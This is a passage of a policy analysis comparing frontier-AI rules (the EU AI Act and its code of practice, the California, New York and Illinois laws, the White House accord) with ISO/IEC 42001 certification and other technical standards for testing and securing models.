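The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, whatever the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, but can argue that its model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power.

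Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into more detailed commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign the code has the same duties under the Act but must show in another way that it meets them. The code is meant to give developers a way to show compliance until European harmonised standards are ready.

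The Safety and Security chapter specifies more of what the framework must contain than the American laws do. A signatory must define risk levels, state its criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable, and describe its safeguards at each level. It must also estimate when one of its models will reach a higher risk level than any of its existing models has. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must take further measures before going ahead.

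Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI is a signatory, so it has to assess harmful manipulation for the EU even though its own framework no longer covers persuasion.

Before releasing a model, a signatory normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The office also receives the full framework, while the public may see only summaries. California law requires a company to publish its framework but doesn't routinely give officials the redacted parts.

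The code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for certain other serious harms. Theft of model weights counts as a serious breach even if no one has been hurt.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
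|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Framework | Approach to ten matters | The same ten matters, "in detail" | Approach to the same ten matters | Risk levels, acceptance criteria, safeguards, security and responsibilities |
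| First incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
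| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and outside audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

Illinois has two start dates because its law takes effect before some of the main duties begin. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the framework and the annual outside audit until 1 January 2028, but does not delay incident reporting. The EU also gives models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

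### How a company's own policy becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The penalty clause lists failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" as a violation. These provisions make a developer's voluntary commitments legally binding, although the state has not written or approved them.

Suppose a company's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every frontier model before release, but the company falls behind schedule and releases a model without the test. In 2024 it would have faced bad publicity. Now California's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million, without having to prove that the model was dangerous or that the test would have found anything. Only the attorney general can sue under this clause.

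New York has the same rule, with a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations. An earlier text of the Illinois act also lists breach of a company's own framework and failure to obtain the required audit as violations. *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports that the enacted law has the same maximum penalties as New York's.

A separate rule forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but this defence doesn't cover breaking the framework itself. A company that misread its own policy could therefore still be liable for breaking it, although the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

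Whether a policy states a firm duty or only an aim now matters in court, because a missed publication date is much easier to prove than a failure to "aim to minimize" redactions. A prosecutor must also establish which document is the legally required framework, and OpenAI, for example, has both a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework.

Federal guidance can become binding in a similar way. California and New York can let a developer follow a federal document on incident reporting whose requirements are at least as strict as the state's. If a developer chooses this option, violating the federal requirements also violates state law, even if the document is only guidance.

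In Europe, by contrast, the Commission can fine a company for failing to meet its duties under the AI Act. A breach of the company's own framework would be evidence of such a failure, but following the framework does not by itself protect the company, because the Commission can find the framework inadequate. The fines can also be much larger. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

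### The incentive to promise less

Penalising broken promises gives companies a reason to make fewer promises and to word them vaguely. If company A promises two independent tests of every model and carries out only one, while company B promises to "consider external testing where appropriate" and carries out none, A has broken the law and B probably hasn't, even though A was more careful.

The fines are probably too small to produce this effect alone. For a company that barely qualifies as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. A court ruling that a company had broken its own safety policy would probably do more damage, especially if people harmed by its models cited the ruling in other lawsuits.

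It is hard to tell whether companies have already weakened their policies for this reason. About eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic moved many of its strictest demands into recommendations for the whole industry, but it attributed the change to its competitors' likely behaviour, not to the new law. The timing is consistent with either explanation.

The state laws give some protection against weak promises. A company must address all ten matters and publicly justify any material change, so critics can see when it has removed a commitment. New York's office could use its rule-making power to demand more information. But none of this sets a minimum level of safety. According to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), a bill introduced in the New York State Senate on 15 May 2026 would require the state's AI office to set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic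 risk. The bill went to committee the same day.

With a minimum standard, company B could no longer comply by promising almost nothing. But officials would have to decide what is safe enough, which SB 53 was designed to avoid while the evidence is still limited.

### Does the compute threshold still identify the frontier?

The American laws use computing power as a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be, but 10²⁶ operations may no longer be the right threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations, and often far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities.

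Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. All three state laws count the computation used for pretraining and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages, which suggests that the explanation is not that Anthropic counted only pretraining.

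When a developer builds a new model by modifying an older one, the laws also count the original training run towards the new model's total computing power. A company that releases a series of models built on the same base could therefore understate the legal total if it counted only the latest round of training.

The state definitions do not mention computing power used to produce training data. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, uses it to generate millions of worked solutions, and trains a smaller model from scratch on those solutions with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The smaller model may have much of the larger one's ability but seems to fall below the threshold. The preamble of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes synthetic data generation in the computing power to be counted.

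The laws may still apply to Anthropic despite its statement, because a company that trains even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute.

Even so, many duties depend on the individual model. A frontier developer that releases a model below the threshold need not publish a transparency report for it or report incidents involving it, although California and Illinois encourage incident reporting. Anthropic's policy promises Risk Reports on all its public models, but a court might find that breaking this promise for a model below the threshold is not a violation, because the legally required framework applies to frontier models. California's whistleblower protections, however, cover catastrophic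 risks from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models.

Better algorithms will make the problem worse. Nesov considers a case in which Anthropic's Fable 5.0 required 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods make training three times as efficient. A company could then train an equally capable model with 10²⁶ operations. The laws apply only above that number, so they would not cover the new model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

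SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider how early and easily a company can tell that it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Outsiders have difficulty verifying how much computing power a company uses. McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate how much Anthropic uses, so outsiders may well have assumed that the threshold covered models that were below it. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

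A lower threshold would cover more models for a while. At the EU's level of 10²⁵, the presumption would still cover a model trained with a tenth of the computing power set by the American threshold. Another option is to measure what training has achieved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code. A legal threshold based on loss alone could therefore miss a model that became dangerous late in training.

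Legislators could instead apply the duties to every powerful model from any company that has trained at least one model above the threshold. This would close the gap for Anthropic but not for a new company that reached the frontier with less computing power.

### Federal testing and the White House accord

The federal government has tried to examine frontier models without creating a formal licensing system. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licence requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

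*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the administration's voluntary testing framework a licensing system in practice. A company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test if officials can block its product by other means. Outsiders also have little basis for judging the tests. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

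The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which some outlets call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, covers how companies supervise themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the Biden administration's commitments in 2023, did not sign.

The accord has four layers: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Large companies supervise their finances in a similar way. Staff operate the controls, other staff check that they work, an outside auditor examines the evidence, and directors are responsible for acting on the auditor's findings. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire their external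 auditors, and the accord sets a further deadline of 31 January 2027.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The phrase "morally binding" has no legal force, and the accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

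The accord still calls for outside audits, which neither California nor New York requires. It could also gain legal force indirectly through California's SB 53, which requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a signatory made a firm promise of regular external audits in its framework and then failed to hold one, California's attorney general could sue. The attorney general could not sue on that basis if the company had made the promise only in the accord.

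## What does the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard require, and what does a certificate show?

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they take account of recognised standards. Several developers already hold certificates for the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. Any organisation that provides or uses AI products can adopt the standard, from a sole trader to a company that trains frontier models.

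### What the clauses require

Clauses 1 to 3 contain the scope, references and definitions, and an auditor checks the organisation against clauses 4 to 10. These follow the same structure as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, so a company already certified to either standard has done much of the preparation.

The table summarises the requirements. For clauses 4 to 6, it uses the text of the standard (ISO, 2023). For clauses 7 to 10, it mainly follows the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* (2025), by the audit firm BARR Advisory. The last column gives examples.

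| Clause | What the organisation must do | What an AI developer might show an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which AI work the management system covers, and which laws and outside expectations affect it | A written scope listing products and teams |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibility | The policy, and the name of the person who reports on it to top management |
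| 6. Planning | Set criteria for acceptable risk, assess and treat risks, assess effects on people and society, and set objectives | A list of assessed risks and a plan for reducing the largest |
| 7. Support | Provide competent staff and keep documents up to date | Training records and the version history of a test procedure |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Dated test results for each release |
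| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure how well the system works, audit it internally and have top management review it | An internal audit report and minutes of the review |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | A record of a missed test and the change that prevents a repeat |

Clause 4 lets the organisation decide what its management system covers. If the system covers only part of a company, "top management" means the people who run that part. The leaders who adopt the AI policy could therefore be the heads of a cloud division, with no say over how a research division trains its models.

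Clause 6 is the most relevant to severe risks. The organisation must write criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and consequences, compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. The method must produce consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. The organisation can define risk to suit its sector, but it must assess consequences for individuals and societies, not only commercial losses.

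Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous help with chemistry. The developer decides the risk is above its limit, adds a classifier to screen requests, and tests the chatbot again. A designated manager then approves the risk treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk. An auditor can trace every step in the records, but the developer set the limit and employs the manager who accepted the risk.

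### The 38 controls and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A of the standard lists 38 reference controls, which are procedures or measures for managing an organisation's risks. They cover nine areas: AI policy, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. 365agents, which sells voice agents, offers customers a document that maps its processes to each control, according to its help page *ISO/IEC 42001*.

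Clause 5 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to put an AI policy in writing, communicate it to staff and make it available to interested parties "as appropriate". The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a basis for setting objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving its management system. A frontier developer could make its safety framework part of this policy, but the standard does not require the policy to include thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

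Control A.3.2 requires the organisation to define who is responsible for what and tell its staff. Under clause 5, someone must also have the authority to ensure that the management system conforms to the standard, and someone must report on its performance to top management. For a developer, one important role is stopping a launch after a bad test result. An auditor could ask several employees separately who can do this and compare their answers with the written procedure.

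The controls in A.5 cover impact assessment. The organisation needs a process for assessing how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must take account of the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions where the system operates. The organisation must document the result and use it in its risk assessment, but it can choose whether to share the result with outsiders.

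"Foreseeable misuse" covers many of the dangers that safety frameworks address, since any developer of a capable chatbot can foresee that someone will ask it for help with a weapon. An auditor would have good grounds for a nonconformity if the developer's assessment omitted this possibility, but would find it harder to object if the developer had considered the danger and judged it tolerable.

An organisation chooses the controls it needs, compares them with the 38 in Annex A to check for omissions, and adds its own where the annex does not cover its needs. It does not have to use all 38, but it must record its choices in a Statement of Applicability that justifies both the controls it includes and those it leaves out. For example, a company that only uses other firms' models might leave out some controls on training data, but a company that trains its own models would struggle to justify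 doing so.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance summary, auditors check that the organisation has adopted the necessary controls, has good reasons for leaving any out and has documented any it added. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two certified developers may therefore protect their models quite differently, so a customer comparing them needs both Statements of Applicability.

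### How a company gets and keeps a certificate

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, a supplement for AI published in July 2025. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the requirements of both in a checklist titled *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

Stage 1 of the audit is a document review. The certifier studies the company's AI policy, risk assessment and management system design to judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. It tells the company about any weaknesses that could become nonconformities, so the company can fix them before stage 2 begins. The certifier can also postpone or cancel stage 2.

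In stage 2 the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch people work and read records, normally on site, although they can do some of this remotely if the risk to the audit is acceptable. They must also confirm that the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures", so if a developer has made its safety framework part of the management system, the auditors should check whether it follows the framework. SB 53 also makes following the framework a legal duty.

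Auditors examine only a sample of the evidence, and they must tell the company that this makes their conclusions uncertain. Suppose a developer released 50 model updates in a year and skipped the required risk review for two of them. If an auditor picks five updates at random, the chance of missing both failures is 45/50 × 44/49, or about 81 per cent. With a sample of 20, it is still about 36 per cent. A good auditor would improve these odds by deliberately choosing riskier releases, but a report that finds no failures does not prove that the company followed its procedure every time.

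When auditors find a failure, they record a nonconformity against a specific requirement and describe the evidence. They are not allowed to suggest the cause or a solution. The company has to find out why the failure happened and propose a correction. If two models went out without review, for instance, the company might discover that its release software never checked for a signature.

A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity. For minor ones, it only needs to accept the company's plan to correct them. If the certifier can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. The people who carried out the audit can't decide whether to grant the certificate.

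The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out a smaller surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full recertification audit in the third. A surveillance audit covers internal audits, complaints, changes to the system and what the company has done about earlier nonconformities. The certifier must suspend the certificate if, for example, the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses a scheduled audit. If the company does not fix the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

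This timetable is slow for a frontier developer such as Anthropic, which can revise its safety framework several times between yearly audits. Certified companies must report important changes to the certifier without delay. The rules' examples of such changes include new owners, new managers and major changes to the management system, but not the release of a more capable model. The certifier can also audit at short notice, for instance after a complaint.

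### Who may carry out the audit

The supplement for AI, ISO (2025), bans certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Certifiers also may not do a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They may teach a public course on AI management, but may not recommend specific solutions to a client. These rules are meant to prevent conflicts of interest like the one Arthur Andersen had at Enron.

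Each auditor needs university-level education or equivalent training, four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's experience related to AI systems. Auditors must also have completed at least 24 hours of relevant training and taken part in earlier management system audits. A team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three information security audits can count instead.

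One year of work with AI may be enough for an auditor to check whether a developer followed its testing procedure, but probably not to judge whether a test of biological weapons capability would detect a dangerous model. The audit team as a whole must be competent in everything the certificate covers. It can bring in technical experts to advise the auditors, but those experts may not act as auditors.

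The supplement also specifies how to calculate audit time. The underlying rules account for the client's complexity, its sites, the risks of its products and the results of earlier audits. A certifier can divide the time among its auditors but may not reduce the total, and it must add time if it needs to evaluate corrections. These rules make it harder for certifiers to compete by offering quick audits.

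Developers may be reluctant to show auditors their source code or data. Before the audit, the certifier must ask what the company will withhold and decide whether it can still audit the system adequately. If not, the audit can't go ahead until the two sides agree on access. A company can therefore be certified without showing the auditors everything, as long as the certifier considers what it does show sufficient.

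Accreditation bodies assess the certifiers and can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria. According to Anthropic (2025), the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited Schellman, which issued Anthropic's certificate. Microsoft obtained one of its certificates from Mastermind, which the International Accreditation Service had accredited. Microsoft calls Mastermind "ISO-accredited", but ISO writes standards and does not accredit anyone. State laws on AI audits can set their own rules on who may conduct them.

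### Which developers hold certificates

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, six months before the supplement on auditing AI management systems came out. The announcement describes the certificate's scope only as "our AI management system". Anthropic also lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. That page refers users of consumer products to a separate page.

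Neither description makes clear whether the certificate covers the training of new models, or models that only Anthropic's staff use. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) names the standard but no products or teams. Anthropic makes the certificate available through its online Trust Center.

Google Cloud says Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Manfra (2024) announced accredited certification for Google Cloud in December 2024. Google DeepMind, which wrote the company's Frontier Safety Framework, is not on the list of certified products.

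Microsoft holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that includes OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* also lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A customer that builds on Microsoft 365 Copilot can use the certificate as evidence in its assessment, but must hire an assessor to examine its own controls.

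Amazon's certificate covers four services: Bedrock (through which customers use AI models), Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that the company passed this audit in November 2025 with no findings.

OpenAI does not list an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists audits against ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy, and SOC 2, an American framework for reporting on a company's controls. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* adds two further security standards. Customers can still use an OpenAI model through a Microsoft service certified to ISO/IEC 42001. That certificate is evidence of how Microsoft manages the service, but it provides little information about how OpenAI trained the model.

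### A process standard without a safety limit

The main weakness of ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence of safety is that it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Suppose company A refuses to release any model that answers more than one in 100 dangerous biology questions, while company B allows up to one in four. Both could obtain a certificate if they write down their criteria, run the tests, and have a manager accept the remaining risk.

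The auditor can challenge company B to some extent, because the certifier must ensure that a client has identified the necessary controls based on its risk assessment. If B's own assessment shows that mass casualties are likely and B has no control to prevent them, the auditor can record a nonconformity. But if B argues that a one-in-four risk is acceptable, the standard sets no numerical limit that the auditor could use to reject that argument.

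On Google's certificate for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, EY CertifyPoint warns that the certificate gives no assurance about the company's performance, because the assessment relied on samples. It also grants no immunity from legal obligations. Audits under ISO/IEC 42001 rely on samples too, and NABCB's checklist notes that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must also state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, so a developer can't present it as approval of a particular model.

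Anthropic describes its certificate as independent validation that it has a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, which is close to what this kind of audit examines. It also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements, which is harder to support. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic has testing procedures and follows them, but the standard doesn't specify how rigorous a test for dangerous capabilities must be.

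One argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that the management system it requires supplies much of the organisation that any stricter rule would depend on. For example, to obey a law banning the release of models that can help novices make biological weapons, a developer must know which version it tested, who read the results and who can stop the launch. It also needs a way to find out why a test went wrong and prevent a repeat. Without these, a company could break the law without noticing, and an inspector would have few records to examine.

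A process standard can also last longer than a fixed limit. The 10²⁶ threshold in the American laws may already miss dangerous models, whereas a requirement to assess foreseeable misuse still applies when models gain new abilities. A management certificate can also contribute to stricter schemes, because ISO's rules let a body that certifies AI products take it into account and avoid repeating checks. That body would still need separate standards for testing and securing the models.

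This defence is a convincing reason to require organised processes, but it does not make a certificate good evidence that a model is safe. It is also unclear how much certification changed at leading developers, since they already had safety frameworks and testing teams before they sought it. If officials accepted a certificate in place of a safety limit, company B in the earlier example would have no reason to become more careful.

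Adding a limit would not require a new edition of the standard. Clause 5 already requires the organisation to commit to meeting applicable requirements, so if a legislature prohibited models like company B's, B would have to include that prohibition in its management system. Its auditors could then ask how B ensured compliance.

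## Which technical standards cover the models themselves, and who writes them?

ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, how to protect its weights from theft, or how to restrict AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Other documents cover these subjects, but few are formal standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, acknowledges a lack of technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. Assessors therefore design their tests differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

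### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 42, which they set up in 2017. Its voting members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, with one vote per country. These bodies appoint the experts who draft the standards, and many of the experts work for companies that will use the standards.

1. **Proposal.** A national body or another entitled group proposes a subject. The committee takes it on if two thirds of the participating members who vote agree and at least five of them promise experts.
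2. **Drafting.** A working group writes the text, and committee members comment on it.
3. **Enquiry.** National bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment. The draft passes if two thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. **Approval.** If the comments lead to technical changes, the national bodies vote again on a final draft, for eight weeks.
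5. **Publication.** ISO and IEC publish the standard and sell copies.

The committee normally plans to finish a standard in 18, 24 or 36 months. It aims for consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest. The majority can outvote a delegation only after the committee has tried to reconcile the different views.

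Even the shortest schedule is long for an industry in which a developer may revise its safety policy several times a year.

### How a European standard gains legal force

CEN and CENELEC follow similar steps, but the European Commission can start the process and decides whether the result has legal effect. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it sends the two bodies a formal request, and experts in a joint committee called JTC 21 write the drafts. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work and explain the law, but they cannot vote and do not write the text.

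CEN and CENELEC publish the standard after an enquiry and, normally, a formal vote. The Commission then checks whether the standard reflects the law, looking for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then withdraw the citation.

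Citation creates a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. Without a cited standard, the company must work out for itself what quality management the law requires and persuade the authorities that it has done enough. If there is one, the company can show that it followed the standard, and an authority that disagrees has to explain why that wasn't enough. The company can still choose another method, but then it has more to prove.

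EN 18286, on quality management for providers of high-risk systems, was the first AI standard to reach this point. The enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records the standard's adoption on 12 July 2026 and its citation on 14 October. These last steps took just under a year, but the Commission had first asked for AI standards in May 2023.

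The Commission had considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve the same purpose and decided it could not, partly because the standard and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act.

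EN 18286 is of limited use to frontier developers because the Commission's 2025 request covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not the separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Most leading developers rely on the EU's code of practice for those duties. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity. A signatory such as OpenAI can use the code to show how it complies, but it has weaker legal protection than a maker of recruitment software that follows EN 18286.

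### How late standards delayed the AI Act

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, before the Commission had cited any standard for them. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, the duties will begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

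Legislators said they postponed the law mainly because the standards were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce it. The standards are voluntary, so companies could legally have complied without them, but legislators judged that this would cost too much. Relying on standards therefore gives companies that want to delay regulation a reason to prolong the drafting.

At least part of the delay has a more ordinary explanation. The Commission made its first request for standards before legislators had adopted the AI Act, so the experts began drafting for a law that was still changing. The Commission replaced that request in 2025. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

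CEN and CENELEC then shortened the process. An AI standard can now skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, and the experts will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Suppose a consumer group points out during the enquiry that a required test misses a common kind of failure. Normally the experts could correct the test before publication, but under the shorter process they could publish it uncorrected. Companies could then use the faulty test to gain legal protection unless the Commission noticed the flaw and refused to cite the standard.

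### How NIST writes guidance

Staff at NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, publish draft guidance, collect public comments and decide on the final text themselves, without a vote. NIST asked for suggestions for its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021 and published it free of charge in January 2023.

The government of the day can change NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) more easily than an ISO standard, because NIST doesn't need a vote, whereas an ISO committee needs the agreement of many countries. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A revised version is in progress, according to a notice above the framework.

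NIST does most of its work on frontier models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI tests developers' models and writes voluntary guidance on how to test them.

### What exists for testing models

The documents in this table come from the bodies described above and four others: the Frontier Model Forum; RAND, the research institute whose security scale Anthropic uses; the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA); and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents.

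| Document | Writer | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | AI risks in general | Advisory, under revision |
| Guidance on misuse and on benchmark tests | NIST, through CAISI | Testing and releasing advanced models | Advisory |
| EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC | Quality management for high-risk systems | Voluntary, gives presumption of conformity |
| prEN 18228 | CEN and CENELEC | Risk management for high-risk systems | Draft, sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
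| Third-party assessment report | Frontier Model Forum | Outside tests of frontier models | Advisory |
| Security levels | RAND | Protecting model weights | Advisory |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Agents | Certifiable |
| SOC 2 criteria | AICPA | Controls over information systems | Basis for an accountant's report |

None of these documents is legally binding on its own, but if a large developer promises in its safety framework to follow one, SB 53 makes that promise binding.

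NIST's framework is the most general. It recommends, among other outcomes, that a system's "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance" before anyone deploys it. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation sets that tolerance itself.

CAISI's guidance is more specific to advanced models. Its guidance on misuse, which reached a second draft in January 2025, advises developers to check that they have managed this risk before they deploy a model. A January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests advises evaluators to measure the uncertainty in their results. For example, if a model solves 12 of 30 hacking tasks, its score is 40 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 25 to 58 per cent. A developer with a threshold of 50 per cent could not be confident from this test that the model was below it.

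The Frontier Model Forum's report describes how outsiders can examine a developer's tests. They can repeat the tests, which is most useful when a model has scored just below a threshold. They can review whether a test measures the right thing, such as whether a hacking exercise requires a real attacker's skills or only skill at puzzles. They can also use their own methods, such as trying to get past the model's safeguards.

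The report describes methods usefully, but an auditor could enforce very little of it. It states that replication "may involve a near-identical model version and comprehensive documentation". In ISO and IEC standards, "may" expresses permission, so a developer could give its assessors a noticeably different model without breaking any requirement, although the assessors' results might not apply to the released version.

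European law on high-risk systems is stricter on this point. Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider chooses the numbers but must do so before the test, so it cannot lower the pass mark after a bad result. The corresponding draft standard is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228. Article 17, the basis for EN 18286, requires test procedures for use "before, during and after the development" of a system. A rule like Article 9's for frontier models would let an auditor check whether the developer set its thresholds before testing.

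### What exists for securing model weights

RAND published its scale for the security of model weights in 2024. It defines each of the five levels by the attackers that a company should be able to stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
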